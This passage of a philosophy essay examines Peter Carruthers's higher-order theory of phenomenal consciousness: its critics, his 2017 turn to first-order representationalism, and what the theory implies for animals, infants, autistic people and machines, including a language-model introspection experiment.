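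Diana Pérez (2008), in *Why Should Our Mind-Reading Abilities Be Involved in the Explanation of Phenomenal Consciousness?*, replied that Carruthers expected a theory of experience to explain too much. He wanted it to explain why people regard their experiences as private, indescribable and known with certainty, and why there seems to be an explanatory gap. Pérez thought these are facts about how people think about experience. They depend on the concepts our mind-reading abilities give us, and a first-order theorist can explain them separately. She argued that someone who sees red is usually conscious of red, not of something's appearing red, and distinguishes appearance from reality only when thinking about what they see.

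This is a good reply to the first argument. Carruthers may be right that recognising an experience requires some further representation of it, but it does not follow that the experience had no feel before anyone could recognise it. That conclusion requires the further premise that an experience has a feel only if the experience itself, and not just the world, appears a certain way to its subject. Carruthers thought this premise was obvious, but Pérez, who wanted a theory of the kind of experience people share with infants and other species, thought it was false.

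Pérez's reply to the second argument is less successful. She distinguishes automatic from rationally controlled behaviour and says that only percepts available for rational control have feel, so the absent-minded driver's perceptions of the road have none. This sorts the cases sensibly, and more plausibly than Tye did when he held that the driver's experience had a feel. But Carruthers had already allowed that a first-order theorist could sort them. He wanted to know why availability for rational control should make the difference.

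Pérez was more effective when she applied Carruthers's demand for explanation to his own theory. He had completed his account with purely recognitional concepts, which by definition cannot be analysed in terms of causal role. She found it paradoxical to call first-order theories insufficiently reductive and then add concepts that nobody can reduce. Carruthers answered that his theory explains why we have such concepts without having to analyse them. That is a reasonable defence, but Pérez saw no reason why a first-order theorist could not explain them too.

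Pérez also suspected that the dispute might be partly verbal. Tye says that a conscious percept is one poised for use by the cognitive system, which in a normal adult includes a mind-reading faculty. If that faculty is an essential part of the system, then Tye and Carruthers describe the same arrangement and differ only over which part of it to call feel. Pérez thought they really disagreed only if *seems red* is a perceptual content and not just a possible thought, and she complained that Carruthers had not explained how such a content could be both fine-grained and conceptual. She seems to have misread him here, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his theory as not requiring this content to be conceptual. The disagreement is therefore real, and concerns whether percepts have this extra content and whether feel depends on it.

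### Feelings out of reach

Alex Byrne, reviewing the 2000 book in 2001, turned Carruthers's second argument against him. He imagined a person with an extra mind-reading faculty, attached only to the visual system that guides movement. By Carruthers's reasoning, the percepts in that system would acquire contents like *seems round*, although the person could neither report them nor use them in conscious thought. To deny that these percepts had any feel, Carruthers would have to add that a conscious percept must also be available for report. He would then be relying on an unexplained difference in causal role, as he had accused first-order theorists of doing.

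Carruthers replied that such a case is unlikely. As far as anyone knows, higher-order thought has evolved only once, somewhere among the great apes and their human descendants, and a second faculty for it is unlikely to be hidden in the visual system. But he accepted that the case is logically possible, and that the percepts in it would have a feel. He refused to add a requirement of reportability because he thought dual content fully explains the feel and reportability would add nothing to the explanation.

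In the 2000 book, Carruthers had already accepted the stranger consequence that a Freudian unconscious, if there were one, would probably have experiences with feel. Each person would then contain two separate centres of subjectivity. He reasoned that the unconscious would need to perceive the world to produce its revealing slips of the tongue, and would need to think about how things seem to the conscious mind. The conclusion did not trouble him, because he thought Freud's theory almost completely false. He suggested that we find such cases hard to imagine only because we can report any experience we deliberately imagine.

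This is consistent, but it damages his case against first-order theories. If D.F. had Byrne's extra faculty, Carruthers would have to say that the shape of a block looked a certain way to her even though she sincerely denied having any idea of its shape. He treated a similar consequence of Tye's view as a serious objection, but when his own view had it, he explained away the intuition that feel must be accessible. He can reply that Tye's view has the awkward consequence for actual people such as D.F., whereas Byrne's case is imaginary. But if the intuition comes only from what we are used to, as Carruthers says, it is not strong evidence against Tye either.

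### The reversal of 2017

Carruthers eventually defended first-order theories against his own attack in *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017). After reexamining both of his old arguments, he concluded that he had rejected first-order theories on inadequate grounds. Closer To Truth's *Carruthers's First-Order Representationalism* quotes his verdict: "Neither argument now seems to me to have been successful."

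As a positive reason for changing sides, he also cited extensive evidence that conscious experience occurs together with the global broadcasting of fine-grained perceptual contents in the brain. He wrote that a first-order theory accommodates this evidence most easily. On his new view, a percept of a tomato has a feel because the content *red* is available to many systems at once, and it does not also need the content *seems red*. His 2000 book also held that conscious percepts are widely available, but it explained their feel by their availability to higher-order thought in particular, so Closer To Truth is mistaken in crediting the book with much the same position as his new one.

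The evidence about broadcasting could not have decided between the two theories alone, because both predict that experience and broadcasting go together. Carruthers's earlier theory implied that percepts with feel are widely broadcast in human beings, since the mind-reading system is one of several that draw on the same store. It mattered more that Carruthers withdrew his two old arguments. Without an argument that the second content is needed, the first-order theory has the advantage of being simpler, because it leaves that content out.

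Carruthers defended global workspace theory in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), which Jonathan Simon, in a review, calls a comprehensive case for the theory. Higher-order thought still had a role in his account. In *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), a post on The Brains Blog, he wrote that the states we pick out when we think about our own experiences cannot be separated from their causal roles, which include being available for report, reflection and higher-order thought. He used this to argue that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still thinks the dispositional theory is better than Rosenthal's actualist one.

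Some experiments seem to favour higher-order theories. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found conditions in which people could tell stimuli apart equally well but reported seeing less, and they linked the difference to activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a follow-up in which magnetic stimulation of that region affected people's awareness of what they saw without impairing their performance. If experience changes while perception stays equally good, something beyond perception seems to be involved. A first-order theorist can reply that this may be broadcasting, since a percept may be good enough to guide a choice between two stimuli without being broadcast widely. These results therefore do not settle the dispute.

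The evidence for broadcasting has become less clear since Carruthers changed his mind. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment in *Nature* that tested global neuronal workspace theory, the best-known account of how the brain broadcasts information, against a rival called integrated information theory. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, as the workspace updated its contents. The second burst was generally missing. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about some aspects of what people saw but little about others. Integrated information theory failed an important test too, because the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony it predicted at the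 back of the brain.

These results count against a particular account of where and when broadcasting happens. They count less against Carruthers's more general claim that conscious percepts are available to many systems, because that claim does not require a second burst or a special role for the prefrontal cortex. All the images were easy to see, so the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception, the comparison his claim most depends on. The results do make the claim of "extensive evidence" look less secure than it did in 2017. But they do not support the theory he abandoned, which relied on the same broadcasting and added a second content to it.

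## What the theory implied for animals, children and machines

The dispositional theory holds that phenomenal consciousness requires a grasp of how things seem. A creature without that grasp might see, want and remember a great deal, but there would be nothing it is like for it to do so. Carruthers accepted this consequence, and in his chapter on inner sense he restricted phenomenal consciousness to humans and perhaps the other great apes. But he wrote that if chimpanzees or dolphins turned out to have higher-order thoughts, they would be phenomenally conscious too.

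### Animals

Carruthers had reached a harsher conclusion more than a decade earlier in *Brute Experience* (1989), using an early form of reflexive thinking theory. He assumed that nobody would seriously credit dogs, pigs or chickens with the conscious thinking that this theory required. All their experiences, including their pains, would then be nonconscious, like those of the absent-minded driver.

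Pain was a difficult case because people have no everyday examples of unfelt pain comparable to absent-minded driving. The nearest example Carruthers could find was a soldier who jerks his hand off a red-hot gun barrel in battle and notices nothing, and he admitted that this might be a mere reflex. So he imagined a woman called Mary, who screams and pulls away when someone hurts her legs but sincerely says that she feels nothing. He argued that if she were screaming among the injured after an accident, a doctor who knew of her condition should treat the others first. Carruthers thought animals were in Mary's position, and concluded that it was "morally objectionable" to relieve their pain with time and money that ought to go to human beings.

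*Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) likens this argument to Descartes's view of animals and calls Carruthers's notion of pain absurd and poorly defended. By then Carruthers had withdrawn the moral conclusion, but he still thought that most animals' pains have no feel.

Most people are sure that there is something it is like for a cat to smell cheese. In his 1998 article, Carruthers explained this conviction as a side effect of imagination. When we wonder what the cat's experience is like, we imagine having it, and the experience we imagine has a feel because we don't know how to imagine an unfelt perception from the inside. This plausibly explains why we would believe that cats have conscious experiences even if they didn't. But it gives no reason to think that they don't, so the case against conscious experience in cats depends entirely on Carruthers's theory.

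Robert Lurz argued in 2002 that the belief that animals have conscious experiences has a better basis than imagination. When someone freezes on meeting a grizzly bear, we explain it by how the bear consciously looked to them. Animals freeze too, so Lurz thought we should explain their behaviour in the same way. Carruthers replied, as he did about choosing a tomato by its colour, that the percept has a feel, but what it represents about the world is enough to explain the behaviour. This reply works against Lurz, but it also implies that feel makes almost no difference to what people do, which Carruthers accepted might be true.

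Other higher-order theorists tried to avoid the conclusion by requiring simpler thoughts of animals. Rocco Gennaro suggested that an animal need only think of one experience that *this* is distinct from *that*. Carruthers asked what would make this a thought about two experiences rather than two colours. If the animal needs a concept of experience, Gennaro's requirement is no easier to meet, and if it perceives its experiences, he has adopted inner-sense theory. Lycan thought that inner sense might be widespread among animals because it could help them combine their perceptions. Carruthers answered that no scientist working on how the brain binds colour to shape thinks it does this by representing its own experiences. He seems to me right on both counts, and a higher-order theory of his kind cannot easily be changed to count many more animals as conscious.

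### Young children and autistic people

The same reasoning applies to children. In 1998 Carruthers put the start of phenomenal consciousness at about age three, when children begin to understand appearances, though he noted that better experiments kept lowering the age. Dretske found it implausible that two-year-olds and four-year-olds have fundamentally different kinds of experience. Carruthers replied that the world looks the same to both, but that the younger child is "blind to the existence and nature of their own experiences". That is a large difference in what the children know about themselves, but Dretske was asking whether they differ in what they feel, and the reply settles that only for someone who already accepts a higher-order theory.

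The implication is most uncomfortable for pain, since on this theory a toddler who screams during an injection would feel nothing. Carruthers made the same claim about babies in 1989. He thought adults should still sympathise with them, as a useful fiction, because how we treat a baby's pain affects the person it becomes.

Autism raised a further problem, and chapter 7 of the 2000 book has a section headed "Of animals, infants, and the autistic". Some psychologists held that autism results from damage to the mind-reading system. Carruthers defended this view in *Autism as Mind-Blindness* (1996) and added that such damage should leave people as blind to their own mental states as to other people's. He cited findings that autistic children have trouble distinguishing appearance from reality and remembering their own false beliefs. In another study he cited, three adults with Asperger syndrome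 carried a device that beeped at random and noted what was in their minds at each beep. Two reported only visual images, with no inner speech or emotion, and the third could report no inner experience at all. Frith and Happé likewise suggested in *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness* (1999) that people who persistently fail tests of understanding false belief may lack self-consciousness.

If that were true, the dispositional theory would imply that some autistic people have no phenomenal consciousness. The evidence is far too weak to support this. The sample was only three people, and the two who reported images had passed quite advanced tests of mind-reading. Carruthers also mentions many reports by autistic people of disordered and fragmentary sensations. Anyone who can describe their sensations this way is thinking about them as experiences, and so meets the theory's condition. Some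 researchers have since argued that self-awareness is intact in autism, and others that autistic people understand one another well and that the misunderstanding between them and non-autistic people is mutual. The theory still implies that anyone, autistic or not, who lacks the concept of an experience has no phenomenal consciousness.

### Suffering without feel

Carruthers's moral view changed while his theory still denied feelings to most animals. In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), he argued that suffering is bad because it involves a frustrated desire, and that pain harms us because we want it to stop. People who have taken certain kinds of morphine say that their pain feels the same as before but no longer bothers them, and there seems to be nothing bad about their state. A masochist may even welcome the sensation.

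Carruthers thought that a creature suffers when it has an active desire for something and, at the same time, an active belief that it is not getting it. He did not count every unfulfilled desire as a harm. Suppose a woman leaves Earth for ever on a rocket without a radio, and lightning later destroys the statue she had commissioned of her late husband. Carruthers thought this does her no harm, because she never finds out. An animal can have the desire and belief needed for suffering without any thoughts about its own mind, as when a hungry dog wants to eat and knows that it is not eating.

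This left the question of whether the frustration must also feel like something. Carruthers imagined a man called Phenumb, who has ordinary perceptions and conscious goals but feels no satisfaction when he succeeds and no disappointment when he fails. If Phenumb struggles at a project that matters to him and asks for help, it seems right to sympathise and help him. Carruthers inferred that the thwarted goal is what deserves sympathy. Unlike a dog, Phenumb also knows that he has desires, but Carruthers saw no reason why that should matter, since the desire itself is what goes unmet.

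He also explained what had gone wrong with his earlier example of a woman, now named Penelope, who is unmoved by the pains in her legs. She is indifferent because she can identify only with her conscious states, so her indifference isn't evidence that the pains do her no harm. This is a good diagnosis, because a dog has no second, conscious point of view from which to disown its pain.

Carruthers's argument from Phenumb to animals is less secure than he supposed. Phenumb can see, hear and feel pain, and he can say what he values and why, so we can easily sympathise with him over a failure he does not feel. It is much less clear that we should still sympathise if he lacked all other feelings too, as a dog does according to the theory. Still, the argument establishes that even if animals' experiences have no feel, that alone does not justify indifference to them, and Carruthers continued to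 defend that position in *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004).

Carruthers's view may even extend sympathy too far. In his 2005 collection, he argued that insects have beliefs and desires of much the same kind as ours. He later treated it as a challenge for ethics to explain why individual insects have no moral claims on us.

### What apes and infants understand

When Carruthers wrote the 2000 book, the evidence suggested that children do not understand false beliefs until they are about four and that chimpanzees may never do so. The evidence on children came largely from tests that required them to answer questions. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published an experiment that required no speech. Fifty-six 15-month-olds watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy then moved to the other box while the actor could not see.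 In those versions, the infants looked longer when she reached for the box that held the toy, as though they had expected her to act on her false belief.

Other experiments measured where a child looks before a person acts, and these have replicated poorly. In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues, two of whom had co-written an influential 2007 study, repeated that study with 160 two-year-olds. Only about half looked towards where the person was about to reach, even when predicting the action required no grasp of false belief. The method is evidently unreliable at that age, which leaves open what two-year-olds understand.

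ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of many laboratories, therefore ran a simpler test of whether toddlers of 18 to 27 months look ahead differently depending on whether a character in an animated chase knows where its quarry has gone. The answer matters little for Carruthers's theory, because he already allowed that children of 18 months can work out who knows something and who does not, and he denied that this was enough for their experiences to feel like anything.

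Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues used the looking-ahead method with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in 2016. The apes watched films in which a person in a King Kong costume hid in one of two haystacks. While the man chasing him was away, King Kong moved and then left. When the man came back, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find King Kong. In a second experiment, with a hidden object, 17 of 22 did the equivalent. The first result could easily be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be.

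In 2019, Kano and colleagues tested whether apes had simply learned that people search where they last saw an object. They used 47 apes and a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, some apes found that they could see through it and others found that they could not. All of them then watched the same film, in which an object moved while an actor was behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked to where the actor would falsely believe the object was. Because both groups saw the same film, the difference must have come from their own experience with the barrier.

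These experiments undermine the confident claim that only humans attribute mental states. Behdadi (2017), in a Swedish article on Carruthers's theory, argued that empirical research already counted against excluding animals. But the experiments do not show that apes or infants meet the theory's condition, which requires them to grasp how things *seem* and to recognise their own experiences as experiences. An ape could pass Kano's test by understanding seeing only as contact that a barrier blocks, which is roughly how Carruthers thought two-year-olds understand it.

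An experiment that Carla Krachun, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2009 comes closer. They offered chimpanzees a large grape and a small one behind lenses that made the large one look smaller. Some of the chimpanzees chose the grape that was really larger. They had not simply learned to pick whatever looked smaller, because they all failed a control test that required that rule. They apparently distinguished how the grapes looked from how they were, though they may instead have kept track of the grapes and ignored the lenses. I think this is some evidence that a few chimpanzees satisfy the theory. Nothing comparable exists for infants, cats or dogs.

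### Machines

The theory implies that a computer could be phenomenally conscious, because it does not restrict phenomenal consciousness to brains. Carruthers wrote in 1998 that phenomenal consciousness will emerge in "any system" with the right organisation, and in the ninth chapter of his 2000 book that any instance of that organisation is sufficient for it. He did not develop the implication for computers. The tenth chapter has a section called "The Joycean machine", which is Dennett's name for the stream of thought that he believes culture and language install in the human brain.

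The conditions that Carruthers set for creatures in general would apply to a machine as follows:

- It would need perceptual states that are finer-grained than its concepts. A system that dealt only in sentences about colours would not qualify.
- It would need a faculty that forms thoughts about those states. It is not enough for a system to register its own activity, as the visual system may do when it corrects for movements of the eyes.
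- That faculty would have to understand experience as something that can be partial, private or misleading. Thoughts about its own intentions would not be enough.
- It would have to recognise its experiences directly, without working out from its behaviour or from general knowledge what they must be.

Under the theory, a machine might have feelings that it could never report, because Carruthers refused, when Byrne pressed him, to make the ability to report experiences a requirement for having them.

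Models that accept images plausibly meet the first condition, because they encode far more detail than they can describe. They can explain why a straight stick looks bent in water, but this does not show that they apply the distinction between how things look and how they are to their own states, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing about appearances. The last condition is therefore the most worth testing.

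Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested something like it in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a language model, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. The strongest models almost never reported an injection when there had been none. In the successful cases, the model reported an injection before the concept had appeared in its output, so it cannot have inferred this from its own words.

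This is evidence of some direct access to internal states, which is more than many people expected, but it falls short of Carruthers's condition. On his theory, a percept represents itself only if the system is regularly disposed to recognise it. The model recognised concepts such as "bread" rather than fine-grained percepts, and it did so only one time in five, under settings chosen by the experimenter.

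Broader assessments of AI also use higher-order theories, but not Carruthers's version. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 indicators of consciousness, and they set out the method again in a 2025 journal article. They took four of the indicators from higher-order theories, relying mainly on Hakwan Lau's idea that the brain monitors whether its sensory signals are reliable. In 2023 they found that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

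On Lau's theory, the brain tags a percept as reliable without representing it again, so a system could meet these indicators without any concept of experience. According to a talk abstract listed on World Wide, this kind of monitoring might be more widespread among animals than global broadcasting is. A higher-order theory therefore need not be restrictive about which systems are conscious, and Carruthers's implications apply only to theories that require thoughts about experience.

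### No fact of the matter

Since 2018 Carruthers has argued that the question of whether animals are conscious has no answer, although the first-order theory he adopted in 2017 might have been expected to lead him to conclude that many are. His argument starts from the claim that phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, explains that Carruthers thinks consciousness is like being square, which a figure either is or isn't, rather than like being bald, which has borderline cases. In a post on The Brains Blog, Carruthers grants that someone going under an anaesthetic may hear only an indistinct mumble, but says that it is still definitely like something to hear it.

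In humans, Carruthers continues, global broadcasting is also all-or-nothing, because brain activity either crosses a threshold and spreads or does not. But other species have systems that resemble ours only in some respects. A monkey's percepts may be available for planning and memory but hardly at all for thoughts about experience. Our concept of consciousness comes from recognising our own states, and our use of it does not determine how similar a monkey's state must be to count as conscious. We would have to choose a boundary, because there is none to discover. A commenter pointed out that people with certain kinds of brain damage also lack some of the systems involved. Carruthers accepted the parallel and said that there is also no fact of the matter about whether some of these adults, or infants and young children, are conscious.

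Eric Thomson, another commenter, objected that this does not follow. He argued that cats might be conscious even if we cannot establish this with our concepts, and that a theory is incomplete if it leaves open where experience occurs. Carruthers replied that Thomson was treating experience as a property beyond those a complete science of the cat's mind would describe. If there is no such property, then once we know everything about how the cat perceives, thinks and decides, there is nothing left to find out. I think this is a fair answer for anyone who accepts Carruthers's reduction of consciousness to broadcasting.

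The claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing is the weaker step. Barcellos argues that Carruthers's project contradicts itself, and there is at least a serious tension here. If consciousness just is a kind of broadcasting, and that kind of broadcasting varies by degrees from one species to another, the natural conclusion is that consciousness has borderline cases too. A monkey might be one, while a chimpanzee was clearly conscious and a sponge clearly was not. Carruthers rules this out because it makes no sense to him that a state could be partly like something. But he has always denied that what we can conceive is a reliable guide to the nature of consciousness, and he relied on that denial to answer the zombie argument.

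He adds that the lack of an answer does not matter "in the slightest". He says that what matters about infants is what they can think and perceive and how their minds work. His account of suffering fits this well, because research can establish whether an animal wants something and knows that it is not getting it. The same reasoning would apply to a machine that shared some features of human broadcasting and lacked others. If its engineers could describe it completely, then on Carruthers's present view there would be no further fact to discover about whether it was conscious.
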